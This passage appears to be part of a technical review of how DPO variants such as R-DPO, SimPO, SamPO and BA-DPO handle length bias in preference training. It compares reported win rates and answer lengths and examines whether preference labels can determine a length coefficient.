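SamPO improved all four scores but lengthened the summaries. Ferrara and colleagues also got longer answers from it than from plain DPO on MultiPref. Human annotators judged 78.2% of a 72-billion-parameter model's answers acceptable when it was trained with SamPO, compared with 72.0% when it was trained with DPO. The random sampling seems to matter little, since a version that also updates the reference model gave average lengths of 372 to 378 tokens over three seeds.

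More surprisingly, lowering β shortened SamPO's answers. After one epoch on Llama 3, they averaged 424 tokens at β = 0.5 and 317 at β = 0.01, whereas a smaller β made answers longer in Park and colleagues' experiments with plain DPO. A smaller β lets the model move further from its reference, so SamPO did more than keep answer length stable.

Liu and colleagues trained six models on UltraFeedback and summarized the resulting answers as 10 to 40% shorter than DPO's. The table gives average answer length in tokens and length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2. "Base" models had only basic chat training before the preference stage.

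| Model | Start | DPO | SamPO | R-DPO | LD-DPO | Win rate, DPO | Win rate, LD-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B Base | 220 | 266 | 259 | 198 | 208 | 6.7% | 10.4% |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 452 | 487 | 484 | 461 | 449 | 25.5% | 28.2% |
| Llama 3 8B Base | 167 | 235 | 200 | 155 | 144 | 12.6% | 16.8% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 326 | 393 | 368 | 318 | 308 | 40.2% | 44.0% |
| Qwen2 7B Base | 173 | 204 | 187 | 168 | 155 | 10.2% | 12.1% |
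| Qwen2 7B Instruct | 373 | 437 | 399 | 365 | 356 | 35.6% | 40.9% |

In all six cases, LD-DPO's answers are shorter than the starting model's, and their lengths are within 13 tokens of R-DPO's. A length-neutral loss would not be expected to shorten answers unless the labels favored short ones. We would expect both results if the reference keeps its full sum, because LD-DPO then contains a length term much like R-DPO's.

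LD-DPO also had higher length-controlled win rates than R-DPO on all six models, by 1.9 to 4.7 points. But the comparison favors LD-DPO, because Liu and colleagues tried ten values of ρ for LD-DPO and only one value of α for R-DPO. The best ρ was 0.3 for Llama 2 Chat, 0.5 for Llama 3 Instruct and 0.6 for Qwen2 Instruct.

### AdaDPO and the share due to the loss

AdaDPO multiplies the winner's log-ratio by its own coefficient, β_w, instead of adding a length term. β_w is chosen so that the loss is equally steep in the winner's and the loser's probability. Exact balance requires β_w to be β times e raised to the difference in summed log-ratios. That difference is 10 when DPO's logit is 1 at β = 0.1, so β_w would be about 22,000 times β. Chen, Ciobanu and colleagues therefore use the difference in *average* log-ratios and cap the factor at 2. In the five-token example, the factor is e^0.2, or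 1.22. The version they tested therefore divides by length, but only inside β_w.

The AdaDPO paper compares AdaDPO with DPO by training Llama 3 8B Instruct on UltraFeedback, using 16 combinations of learning rate and β for each method. AdaDPO had the higher length-controlled win rate in 13 of the 16 combinations and shorter answers in 12. Its best run scored 48.3%, against 46.4% for DPO's best. The paper interprets these results as direct evidence that DPO's unbalanced gradients cause it to exploit length.

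The lengths give that reading little support. The best DPO run averaged 1,933 (probably characters), already below the starting model's 1,976, so DPO had not lengthened the answers on average. AdaDPO's best run averaged 1,908, only 1.3% less. Changing the cap moved the average between 1,772 and 1,979, and the loosest cap, which allows the most balancing, gave the longest answers. AdaDPO may still affect length indirectly, though nobody has tested this. A stronger push on winners could keep both answers' probabilities from falling, and a negative m̄ is what gives long winners extra weight.

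SamPO allows a rough estimate of how much of DPO's lengthening comes from the loss, which sums over tokens, and how much comes from the labels. The estimate assumes that SamPO removes only the part caused by the summing. On Tulu 2, SamPO removed 33 of the 110 tokens that DPO had added, or 30%. Across Liu and colleagues' six models, the share removed ranges from 9% to 59%.

But Lu and colleagues' averaging variant removed 81% on Tulu 2, although its logit differs from SamPO's average logit only in scale. The estimate therefore depends heavily on the correction used. The training setup matters too, since DPO lengthened Llama 3 8B Instruct's answers by 67 tokens in Liu and colleagues' experiments and by one token in Lu and colleagues', although both used the same β and preference dataset. The loss probably contributes to the lengthening, but we can't tell from these experiments whether it causes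 a tenth of it or most of it.

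## Whether the labels can determine the length coefficient

Ferrara and colleagues prove that the labels can't determine the length coefficient α. Their method, BA-DPO (bias-adjusted DPO), nevertheless learns α from the labels while the model trains. This is the obvious alternative to setting α by hand, which requires guessing how much length sways the labels.

### A coefficient that learns

The user of BA-DPO declares a feature δ, which is 1 for an answer that has it and 0 for one that doesn't. Each annotator k has a coefficient θ_k, the extra log-odds that this annotator gives to an answer with the feature. With u again standing for plain DPO's logit, the loss for one judgment is

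−log σ( u + θ_k(δ_w − δ_l) ).

If δ were the token count and every θ_k had the fixed value α, this would be R-DPO. BA-DPO trains the coefficients together with the language model. For one judgment by annotator k, the derivative of the loss with respect to θ_k is

−(δ_w − δ_l) · σ( −u − θ_k(δ_w − δ_l) ).

A judgment therefore raises θ_k when the answer with the feature won and lowers it when that answer lost. The change is larger when the result was unlikely under the current logit. If both answers have the feature, or neither does, the judgment does not change θ_k.

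Suppose all annotators share one coefficient θ, and the answer with the feature wins 73 of 100 judgments. If the model is neutral (u = 0), the upward and downward changes to θ cancel when 73σ(−θ) = 27σ(θ), which gives θ = log(73/27) = 0.99. If the model already favors answers with the feature, u accounts for part of the 0.99 and θ stops at a lower value.

The *pooled* version uses one coefficient for all annotators and doesn't need a record of which annotator gave each label. The per-annotator version gives each annotator k a free coefficient θ_k. In a third version, θ_k is the sum of a shared mean and a personal deviation. This version can express the same solutions as the per-annotator version but trains differently.

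### What the votes leave open

In this example, annotators A and B have both judged a long answer and a short one, and the feature is "long". The table shows three ways to divide the same preferences between the model and the annotators, where u is the model's logit for the long answer and β = 0.1.

| u | θ_A | θ_B | Total logit for A | Total logit for B | Model's relative odds of the long answer, compared with the reference |
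|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 | 0.7 | 1.3 | 0.7 | unchanged |
| 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 0.7 | about 55 times higher |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | −0.2 | 1.3 | 0.7 | about 8,100 times higher |

Every row predicts that A picks the long answer 79% of the time and B 67% of the time, so collecting more votes from them cannot show which row is correct, even though the rows describe very different language models.

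The same thing happens on every pair. Add c to the reward of every answer with the feature, and subtract c from every annotator's coefficient:

[ u + c(δ_w − δ_l) ] + (θ_k − c)(δ_w − δ_l) = u + θ_k(δ_w − δ_l).

The c cancels whichever answer wins, so no predicted label changes.

The difference θ_A − θ_B is 0.6 in every row. Both annotators saw the same two answers, so u is the same for both, and only their coefficients can explain why A chose the long one more often. If B also shares a pair with a third annotator, we can compare A with that person through B. Ferrara and colleagues prove that when such chains connect all the annotators, the votes determine every difference between coefficients. The votes then leave only c undetermined, apart from reward shifts that affect both answers in a pair equally, which plain DPO can't detect either. We can learn from the votes that A likes length more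 than B does, but not how much of their shared preference for length is a bias.

This applies to a hand-set α too. If the model is flexible enough, u offsets any α, and the combined logit fits the labels equally well. We therefore can't choose α by minimizing the loss on held-out labels.

The theorem is consistent with an earlier result that may seem to contradict it. BA-DPO takes its model of voting from a ranking method with one bias parameter per evaluator. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) reports a test of that method on simulated evaluators with biases from −5 to 5, which it recovered with a mean squared error below 0.3. The simulation drew the biases evenly around zero, so an estimate that put the shared level near zero by default would have been about right.

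### More votes do not help

In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) prove the same result for language models that act as judges, and note that statisticians have long known closely related results. They also tested it on judgments from four models over 48 sets of answers. In each set, they moved the bias coefficient by up to 1 in either direction and refitted the answers' quality scores each time. The log-likelihood stayed the same to four decimal places in all 48 sets, including sets with 26 times as many comparisons as the smallest.

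A judge's preference for the first answer shown is easier to measure than its preference for longer answers, because an experimenter can swap the order of two answers without changing either one, but can't change an answer's length without changing the answer itself.

Analysts often get a single estimate by adding a prior that favors small coefficients and moderate quality scores. Xu and colleagues show that, with a weak prior on the coefficient, the estimate is close to the slope of the answers' apparent quality against the suspect feature. It therefore treats everything in apparent quality that varies with the feature as bias, which is right only if true quality is unrelated to the feature. On SummEval, a set of machine-written summaries with human scores, people rated longer summaries higher. The method found 52% of the best summaries without correcting for length and 43% with the correction.

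### Choosing the level

Since the labels don't fix c, the person who trains the model has to choose it, whether or not they realize it. Ferrara and colleagues describe two natural choices. One is to anchor to the reference model, so that the annotators' coefficients take up the whole shared preference and the trained model keeps the reference's rate for the feature. The other is to state a target rate t. If a model now produces the feature at rate p, the required shift in reward is

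c = β [ log( t/(1 − t) ) − log( p/(1 − p) ) ].

In one test with signed answers, an 8-billion-parameter model trained with plain DPO signed 96.7% of its answers with a woman's name. Reducing that share to 50% at β = 0.1 requires c = −0.34.

One half is a defensible target for names, but length has no such fair value, so Ferrara and colleagues consider the reference the only sensible baseline for it. Applied strictly, that choice counts all of the annotators' shared preference for length as bias. Someone who treats α as a penalty on length could still choose a target, such as an average answer length.

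Extra data can also determine the level, given an extra assumption. A few judgments from people known to be unbiased would be enough, because their coefficients are zero, but Ferrara and colleagues leave this for future work. Xu and colleagues instead wrote a terse and an elaborate version of each answer and gave both the same quality score. A judge's choices between the two versions then reveal the coefficient directly. With 40 answers in two versions each, changing the coefficient by up to 1 changed the log-likelihood by as much as 173, whereas before it had made no difference.

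Xu and colleagues present this as restoring identification by design, but it works only because they assume the extra words add no quality. Ferrara and colleagues' data also contain pairs that differ only in the name, yet these pairs don't determine c because the model allows the name itself to affect the reward. The assumption is reasonable in Xu and colleagues' experiment because they wrote the elaborations to be free of content, unlike much of the extra text in ordinary preference data.

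GPT-4o-mini chose the elaborated version in every pair with equal content, but it penalized obvious filler. A length coefficient measured with one kind of extra text may therefore be wrong for another.

### Why training settles on a value anyway

BA-DPO begins with the model equal to its reference and the coefficients at zero. Fitting the labels requires a certain total preference for the feature, and whichever of the two changes faster, the model or the coefficient, supplies most of it. Ferrara and colleagues give the coefficients their own optimizer with a learning rate of 0.01, compared with 0.0000005 for the weights of their 0.5-billion-parameter model. The coefficient therefore fits the preference first, which leaves little training signal for the model to learn it.

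So the starting point and the learning rates, rather than any term in the loss, keep the model near the reference's rate. In one check on the signed answers, Ferrara and colleagues trained only a small set of added weights (a LoRA adapter) and varied the model's learning rate. BA-DPO removed 93% of plain DPO's shift toward women's names at the lower learning rate and 72% at one four times higher. The learned coefficient was almost the same both times, 0.68 and 0.67, but at the higher rate, the model had learned part of the bias before the coefficient had grown.

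How the coefficients are written down matters too. A free θ_k learns only from its own annotator's votes, whereas a shared coefficient learns from everybody's. Under plain gradient descent, the average of m free coefficients moves m times more slowly. MultiPref has 227 annotators. Ferrara and colleagues estimate that the optimizer they used reduces the slowdown from 227-fold to about 3.5-fold, but that was still enough to change the result:

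| Version, with length as the feature | Average coefficient | Mean answer length in tokens | Share of DPO's lengthening removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 0.79 | 339 | 51% |
| One free coefficient per annotator | 0.42 | 370 | 17% |
| The same, with votes assigned to annotators at random | 0.44 | 372 | 16% |

The per-annotator version could have matched the pooled solution by setting all its free coefficients to the pooled value. Training didn't reach that solution within the 1,000 steps, so the model wrote longer answers.

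### A test with a planted bias

The bias is known for the signed answers. Ferrara and colleagues simulated 60 annotators, with four votes on each pair. On average, the annotators favored names that US readers associate with women, and names they associate with Black people, by about 1.0 in log-odds each. A third of the annotators had the opposite racial preference. The table gives the probability the model assigns to the favored names.

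| Model and favored names | Reference | Plain DPO | BA-DPO, pooled | Share of shift removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B, women's names | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.55 | 89% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B, Black-associated names | 0.52 | 0.99 | 0.61 | 81% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, women's names | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.49 | 95% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Black-associated names | 0.52 | 0.99 | 0.56 | 93% |

Reward model scores, computed with the signatures removed from the answers, showed no loss of quality compared with plain DPO. The version with a shared mean and personal deviations gave nearly the same models. The deviations recovered the individual annotators' biases well, with correlations of 0.95 and 0.98 between learned and planted values, but they can't affect what the language model writes because the annotator's identity isn't part of its input.

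The weakest result, 81%, is for the trait on which the annotators disagreed. On pairs that differ only in that trait, opposing votes partly cancel, so the favored names win with log-odds of 0.70, although the annotators' average bias is 1.13. The pooled coefficient settled at 0.62 to 0.68, close to the log-odds of the votes rather than the average bias.

BA-DPO also corrects only what the user declares. When Ferrara and colleagues declared only the gender association, the small model still gave Black-associated names a probability of 0.99, and the correction for women's names removed only 28% of the shift.

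This is good evidence that a fast-learning coefficient can keep a shared bias out of the model. We learn little from it about whether BA-DPO finds the right level, because the test's setup made the default correct. The simulated votes came from the same formula that BA-DPO fits, the names had no effect on quality, and the reference started out balanced.

### The learned coefficient for length

Real length preferences have no known correct level. In 58.7% of MultiPref judgments, one answer counts as "long", meaning it has at least 1.5 times as many words as the other, and the long answer wins 73% of those judgments. That win rate corresponds to log-odds of 0.99, which Ferrara and colleagues call the offline estimate because it comes from the labels without training a model. The coefficients learned with the 0.5B model were lower, between 0.77 and 0.81.

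The offline estimate counts every win by the longer answer as bias. The coefficient's gradient reaches zero when BA-DPO predicts that the longer answer wins 73% of the time on average. At a coefficient of 0.79, the model's own logit must therefore favor the longer answer by about 0.2, or somewhat more if the logit varies between pairs. At β = 0.1, a logit of 0.2 means the odds of the longer answer relative to the shorter one have risen about sevenfold.

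Some of that 0.2 probably reflects quality, because the model learns what good content looks like from pairs of similar length, and longer answers often have more of it. Some may also reflect a bias toward length that the model learned before the coefficient had grown, and we can't tell from the labels how much comes from each.

In a single run, Ferrara and colleagues started the pooled coefficient at 0.99 and it fell to 0.84, so too little training doesn't explain the shortfall. The value also depends on the model. The same labels gave 0.69 to 0.71 with Llama 3.1 8B, and 0.61 and 0.66 with Mistral 7B. If the coefficient measured only the annotators' bias, all three models should have agreed.

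### Length as a yes-or-no feature

The 1.5 threshold makes "long" a property of the pair, but Ferrara and colleagues point out that the theorem still holds, because it needs only a value of the feature for each judgment. However, the language model scores one answer at a time, so it can only approximate this feature, for instance with a preference for more tokens.

The model can then only approximately offset a change in the length coefficient. A preference that jumps when one response has 1.5 times as many words as the other predicts slightly different votes from one that rises steadily with each token. We could therefore use the labels to tell which shape fits the annotators better, but not whether their preference for length is a bias.

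The threshold also leaves 41% of the judgments without a length term, and the model can learn about content from these. If every longer answer counted as long, 99.5% of the comparisons would have a length term, leaving almost none for learning about content.

Unlike R-DPO's term, a yes-or-no feature gives the same credit whether the winner is 1.5 or 5 times as long as the loser. Ferrara and colleagues also report estimates for thresholds of 1.25, 2 and 3, and subtracting one group from the next shows how the preference grows:

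| Longer answer's words, relative to the shorter | Share of judgments | Longer answer wins | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 to 1.5 times | 14% | 65% | 0.6 |
| 1.5 to 2 times | 19% | 71% | 0.9 |
| 2 to 3 times | 19% | 74% | 1.0 |
| At least 3 times | 21% | 74% | 1.05 |

The preference for the longer answer levels off once it has about twice as many words as the other. R-DPO's linear length term therefore probably overstates the effect of length for very long winners in these data.

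### Reward models that learn a length preference

A curve can fit this leveling off. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* introduces FiMi-RM, in which a network with about 6,400 parameters predicts an ordinary reward model's scores from length alone. The resulting curve rises steeply up to about 100 tokens and is much flatter after that. Training then alternates between the reward model and the small network, with a penalty on any correlation between the reward and the curve.

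FiMi-RM avoids the theorem by assuming that true reward is uncorrelated with the length curve. The paper acknowledges that people may really prefer more detailed answers, so the correct correlation may not be zero.

With Qwen2.5 7B, the correction lowered accuracy from 81% to 74% on held-out pairs where annotators chose the longer answer, and raised it from 57% to 66% where they chose the shorter one. Overall accuracy hardly changed. We'd expect these changes from weakening a length preference, whether or not the annotators had good reasons to prefer longer answers.

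Having a correction seems to matter more than the exact shape of the curve. When the reward model picked the best of eight answers, the length-controlled win rate was 72.6% with the fitted network, 71.7% with a straight line, and roughly 69% with the ordinary reward model. A polynomial, however, did worse than no correction, at 67.1%.

Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, let the preference for length depend on the prompt instead, since a request for an explanation may call for a longer answer than a factual question. Their reward is

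r(x, y) = q(x, y) + g(x) · l(x, y),

where q is a quality score, l is a length score, and g(x) is a weight that the model computes from the prompt. Training pushes the correlation between q and length toward zero and makes l follow length closely. The labels then determine g through the usual Bradley-Terry loss on the whole reward.

Like FiMi-RM, the method assumes that quality is uncorrelated with length. It also assumes that any length preference in the labels for a kind of prompt is legitimate, and adds it back. Labels can show differences between annotators and that people favor long answers more for some prompts than for others, but they can't show that the preference is justified for any particular prompt.

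Bu and colleagues compared their method with two others on WebGPT, a dataset of answers to open-ended questions. One of these methods balances the training data by length. The other, ODIN, learns separate quality and length scores and discards the length score.

| Reward model | Overall accuracy | Correlation of reward with length | Correct when the longer answer won | Correct when the shorter answer won |
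|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62% | 0.51 | 81% | 36% |
| Length-balanced data | 59% | −0.11 | 56% | 63% |
| ODIN | 58% | −0.07 | 55% | 61% |
| Prompt-dependent | 63% | −0.02 | 70% | 53% |

Bu and colleagues sorted the pairs in the last two columns, which the paper calls "length-sensitive" and "length-neutral", by which answer won rather than by what the prompt required. The table therefore measures agreement with the labels, and an annotator who always picked the longer answer out of habit would make every pair look length-sensitive.

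A correlation near zero also doesn't mean that the prompt-dependent model is neutral about length. It picked the longer answer in 70% of the pairs where the label favored the longer answer, and in 47% of the pairs where the label favored the shorter one. The correlation mixes answers to different prompts, but each preference label compares two answers to the same prompt.

The prompt-dependent version lost its advantage in overall accuracy with two other base models, where it was slightly less accurate than an ordinary reward model. It did better than the ordinary model as a reward for reinforcement learning. The resulting answers averaged 228 in length, compared with 261 under the ordinary reward model and 198 before reinforcement learning. GPT-4o preferred them to the ordinary model's answers in 37% of comparisons and judged them worse in 28%.

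## What the length terms fix

Because the labels can't determine α, researchers have to judge a length term by the models it produces. In the best of the main experiments, which date from 2024, R-DPO and its iterative version kept answers to a reasonable length while the models continued to improve. SimPO scored even higher on benchmarks, but its answers were often longer than DPO's.

### Shorter answers at a given strength of training

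Park and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open language model, on Anthropic's dialogues and the Reddit summaries. They used three values of β (0.05, 0.1 and 0.5) and sampled 256 answers from each trained model. They then used GPT-4 to compare each answer with the one people had preferred in the dataset, presenting the two in random order.

Raising β also shortens plain DPO's answers, but it limits everything else the model can learn. With a perfect fit, raising β from 0.05 to 0.5 makes every preference the model learns from the labels ten times weaker, whereas α reduces only the length preference. If the length term works, an R-DPO model with a small β should write better answers than a plain DPO model with a large β, and they should be just as short.

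Park and colleagues found this on both datasets. R-DPO models with the two smaller values of β matched the average length of plain DPO at β = 0.5. (The paper prints one of these values as 0.01, which was not tested, so it is presumably 0.1.) Their win rates were close to 20% higher on the dialogues and 15% higher on the summaries, and both differences were statistically significant. GPT-4's bias toward long answers is unlikely to explain this, since the average lengths were the same. The R-DPO models had also moved further from the reference in KL divergence, so a model can change a good deal without writing longer answers.

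At equal β, the length term made answers much shorter. The win rate rose slightly on the dialogues and fell slightly on the summaries, but neither change was significant. With 256 comparisons, a win rate near 50% has a 90% confidence interval of about ±5 points, so the experiment could have missed a small gain or loss. Still, a judge that favors long answers should have marked the shorter ones down, so an unchanged win rate may hide some improvement.

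Even with the length term, R-DPO's answers were slightly longer on average than the starting model's, but their lengths were no longer far outside the range of the training data.

### Why DPO stops improving early

DPO's win rate on the dialogues stops improving within a few hundred training steps, and Park and colleagues suspected that length was the reason. They trained two models for two epochs (passes through the data) at β = 0.1, one with α = 0 and one with α = 0.1, which is ten times the largest α in their main dialogue experiments.

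Within the first tenth of an epoch, plain DPO's answers became almost twice as long as the starting model's, and its win rate peaked. After that, only answer length and KL divergence kept rising. The R-DPO model's answers hardly lengthened during training, and its win rate rose steadily. After two epochs, the R-DPO model had a higher win rate than plain DPO, less than 40% of its KL divergence, and answers nearly half as long.

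Park and colleagues suggest that a model trained with plain DPO quickly learns to write at length, which the judge rewards, and then fails to learn subtler features of good answers. R-DPO's gradient weights are consistent with this explanation. From the first step, they are larger for pairs with short winners, and a preference for long answers doesn't help the model fit those pairs.

The comparison somewhat favors R-DPO because it uses the final models. Anyone training with plain DPO would stop near the peak, when the KL divergence was still lower. The comparison also covers only one pair of runs on one small model.

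### Length in the model's own answers

Length explains 30 to 46% of the variance in implicit reward on the trained models' own answers, even with R-DPO, but the dataset's answers show no such pattern. Park and colleagues conclude that lengthening arises outside the training data, where the implicit reward is unreliable. If so, the model that remains after training with a fixed length expert still has a length bias.

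However, we should expect some of this correlation between implicit reward and length even in a model with no preference for length. The average of log(π/π_ref) over tokens sampled from π is a KL divergence, so it can't be negative. Each additional token therefore adds to the implicit reward on average, whatever the model has learned. For tokens sampled from the reference, the average can't be positive. A model whose training had changed only its word choice would give higher implicit rewards to its own long answers than to its short ones.

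A rough calculation, which is not in the paper, shows that this effect could be large enough. Suppose the model's answers average 150 tokens with a standard deviation of 100, and the average log-ratio is 0.02 per token. For small changes in the model, the variance of a token's log-ratio is about twice its mean, or 0.04. If the tokens' log-ratios vary independently, differences in length contribute 0.02² × 100² = 4 to the variance of the summed log-ratio, and differences between tokens contribute 0.04 × 150 = 6. Length then explains 40% of the variance, although nothing in the example favors long answers.

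So the 30 to 46% is weak evidence that a length preference remains. The answer lengths are better evidence, since they increase mildly over the starting model's even with the length term. The dataset's answers show no such pattern, but this doesn't rule out a length preference, because those answers can't show how the model will rank answers unlike them. "Free of length" at best describes the model's behavior on pairs like those it trained on, with an α that happens to suit them.

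### Repeated rounds of training

*Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization* reports the largest effect on length. The experiment started from OpenChat 3.5, a 7-billion-parameter chat model, and ran for three rounds. The first round used existing answers ranked by GPT-4, with no length term. The next two added the length term with α = 0.02. In those rounds, the latest model wrote two answers to each prompt and a 34-billion-parameter reward model picked the winner. A second series of models was trained for three rounds with the same β and no length term.

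The table includes results on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 mostly technical queries. A judge compares each answer with one from an older GPT-4, and the standard win rate does not correct for length. AlpacaEval lengths here and below appear to be in characters.

| Model | AlpacaEval length | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Arena-Hard win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 1,376 | 17.7% | 12.4% | 13.0% |
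| One round, no length term | about 2,060 | 29.6% | 30.4% | 22.1% |
| Three rounds, no length term | about 5,600 | 45.5% | 57.6% | 18.1% |
| Three rounds, length term in the last two | 2,045 | 50.5% | 50.3% | 20.7% |

Without the length term, answers nearly tripled in length between the first round and the third. The paper describes the long answers as full of meaningless repetition and needlessly complex reasoning. Judged by raw win rate, this would still be the best of the four models. (The paper's text gives its length-controlled win rate as 12%, but that seems to be the gap between the two win rates.)

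With the length term, answers were 64% shorter and the length-controlled win rate was 5 points higher. The Arena-Hard result is more convincing because the shorter answers won more often there without any correction for length. On MT-Bench, where a judge rates answers out of 10, the score rose from 6.41 to 7.02.

The model did best on Arena-Hard after one round, and the length term recovered only part of the performance lost in later rounds.

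Average length stayed between 1,938 and 2,058 over the three rounds, which suggests that α = 0.02 roughly canceled the reward model's length preference in this setup. The developers wanted responses of about this length. They had left the penalty out of the first round because leading models on AlpacaEval averaged about 2,000.

### Removing the division from SimPO

Meng and colleagues tested SimPO's division by length by training two models with and without it. The first, Mistral 7B Base, had only basic chat training and learned from UltraFeedback pairs written by other models. The second, Mistral 7B Instruct, was a finished chat model and learned from pairs of its own answers, ranked by a reward model.

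| Model and loss | Length-controlled win rate | AlpacaEval length | Arena-Hard win rate | Arena-Hard length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Base, SimPO | 21.5% | 1,868 | 16.6% | 699 |
| Mistral Base, no division | 11.9% | 2,345 | 9.4% | 851 |
| Mistral Instruct, SimPO | 32.1% | 2,193 | 21.0% | 539 |
| Mistral Instruct, no division | 19.1% | 2,067 | 16.3% | 679 |

Without the division, every score fell sharply, and answers got longer in three of the four comparisons. In the fourth, Mistral Instruct on AlpacaEval, they got 6% shorter, but the length-controlled win rate fell by 13 points. So in that comparison, at least, the division improved the answers in some way other than making them shorter.

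Meng and colleagues also measured how closely an answer's average log-probability tracks its length on held-out data. The rank correlation was 0.82 for SimPO without division by length, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for standard SimPO, which was close to the starting model's. The model trained without the division also tended to give the loser a higher average log-probability when the winner was shorter. This fits the gradient of a loss on summed log-probabilities, which gives very little weight to pairs with short winners.

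These correlations predict the length of a model's answers poorly. Meng and colleagues point out that DPO's answers were about as long as SimPO's or slightly shorter, even though DPO had the higher correlation.

Later results suggest that SimPO may need the division less than the ablation implies. On Mistral Instruct, *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization* (2026) reports a length-controlled win rate of 30.5% for SimPO without the division, compared with the 19.1% above. On Llama 3 8B Instruct, it reports 42.4%, only 2.3 points below Meng and colleagues' result for full SimPO. Different settings may explain the discrepancy. The raw win rate on Mistral Instruct was 38.2%, well above the length-controlled rate, so those answers may still have been long.

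### DPO, R-DPO and SimPO side by side

Meng and colleagues compared the three methods in four settings, tuning each method separately. They later repeated the Llama 3 Instruct setting with labels from a stronger reward model. The first three columns of numbers are length-controlled win rates, and the rest are response lengths on AlpacaEval.

| Setting | DPO | R-DPO | SimPO | Length, start | Length, DPO | Length, R-DPO | Length, SimPO |
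|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Base | 15.1% | 17.4% | 21.5% | 914 | 1,477 | 1,335 | 1,868 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 26.8% | 27.3% | 32.1% | 1,676 | 1,808 | 1,784 | 2,193 |
| Llama 3 8B Base | 18.2% | 17.6% | 22.0% | 1,082 | 1,585 | 1,529 | 1,795 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 40.3% | 41.1% | 44.7% | 1,920 | 1,883 | 1,854 | 1,825 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, better labels | 48.2% | 48.0% | 53.7% | 1,920 | 2,000 | 1,933 | 1,777 |

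R-DPO's answers were shorter than DPO's in every comparison, but only by 1 to 10%. Meng and colleagues chose settings for benchmark performance, which may have favored weaker length control. R-DPO's answers were also shorter than SimPO's on both base models, consistent with Liu and colleagues' finding that R-DPO controlled length better than SimPO on base models. R-DPO's length-controlled win rate was within a point of DPO's except on Mistral Base, where it was 2.3 points higher, and even that gain is uncertain because the standard error of a single win rate is about one point.

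In Meng and colleagues' main results, R-DPO scores 8.0% on Arena-Hard with Mistral Base, below DPO's 10.4%. Their detailed results list the same R-DPO model at 9.9%, with a confidence interval of 8.4 to 11.1%. This overlaps DPO's interval of 9.4 to 11.7%, so the apparent loss may be only a discrepancy between the two tables.

SimPO has the highest length-controlled win rate in every row, but its answers aren't consistently short. In three of the first four settings, they were 13 to 26% longer than DPO's. Because SimPO's length-controlled win rate is higher than its raw one, Meng and colleagues conclude that it exploits length little. On Mistral Instruct, however, the raw rate was higher, at 34.8% against 32.1%. Better control of length explains SimPO's lead most clearly in the last row, where SimPO and DPO both had a raw win rate of 47.5% and SimPO's answers were 11% shorter.

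Besides dividing by length, SimPO drops the reference model and adds the margin γ, so its lead over DPO can't isolate the effect of the division. With γ = 0, SimPO scored only 16.8% on Mistral Base. Length-normalized DPO is a better test of the division because it keeps the reference model and has no margin. On Mistral Base, the division alone raised DPO's score from 15.1% to 21.0%, almost to SimPO's level. On Mistral Instruct, DPO's score fell from 26.8% to 21.7%.

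Meng and colleagues attribute this to the stronger length bias in the first dataset. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives average lengths for two similar datasets. In the UltraFeedback pairs used for base models, winners average 269 tokens and losers 235. In pairs written by Llama 3 Instruct, winners average 357 and losers 366. A length correction has much more to correct in the first kind of data. R-DPO's reductions follow the same pattern. They are 10% and 4% for the two base models and under 2% for the two Instruct models with the original labels.

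### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Several recent papers have repeated these comparisons, mostly on the same models from 2023 and 2024. In *IRPO*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026) tuned all three methods on four of Meng and colleagues' five settings. Huang and colleagues used the 2024 settings with GPT-4o mini as the judge. *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* compares only DPO and SimPO. The table gives length-controlled win rates.

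| Source | Model | DPO | R-DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jang and colleagues | Mistral 7B Base | 15.1% | 17.8% | 21.8% |
| Jang and colleagues | Mistral 7B Instruct | 25.4% | 25.2% | 32.8% |
| Jang and colleagues | Llama 3 8B Instruct | 39.0% | 38.8% | 43.5% |
| Jang and colleagues | Llama 3 8B Instruct, better labels | 46.6% | 46.2% | 50.7% |
| Huang and colleagues | Llama 3 8B Base | 22.9% | 20.9% | 32.3% |
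| Huang and colleagues | Llama 3 8B Instruct | 49.0% | 52.1% | 56.8% |
| *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* | Llama 3 8B Instruct | 41.8% | – | 44.0% |
| *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* | Gemma 2 9B | 66.9% | – | 73.1% |

SimPO beats DPO in all eight rows, by 2 to 9 points. R-DPO ranges from 2 points below DPO to 3 points above it, with an average gain of half a point. The rows are not independent, since they share models and training data, but they are consistent with the 2024 results.

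R-DPO's results on Arena-Hard are less consistent. On Mistral Base, Jang and colleagues found that it scored higher than DPO, 10.8% to 9.3%, and stayed ahead after a correction for length and formatting. On Llama 3 Base, Huang and colleagues found that it scored about 10 points lower than DPO, 28.7% to 38.5%, whereas Meng and colleagues found that it scored slightly higher.

The length term doesn't always shorten answers. *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) compared R-DPO with DPO on two models. R-DPO's answers were 8% shorter on one but 5% longer on the other (1,801 against 1,713). Its length-controlled win rate was about a point higher on both.

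In *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization*, SimPO's answers were about 8% shorter than DPO's on both models. Its raw win rates were 1.8 and 4.3 points lower, but its length-controlled win rates were higher, so which method looks better depends on whether we trust the length correction. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions*, the length-controlled win rate moved by 6 points when only the requested length changed, which is about as much as SimPO usually gains. Brevity alone doesn't produce a high length-controlled win rate, though, since the method proposed in *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization*, which adds a penalty on the reference model's answers, had the longest answers and the best length-controlled win rates on both models.

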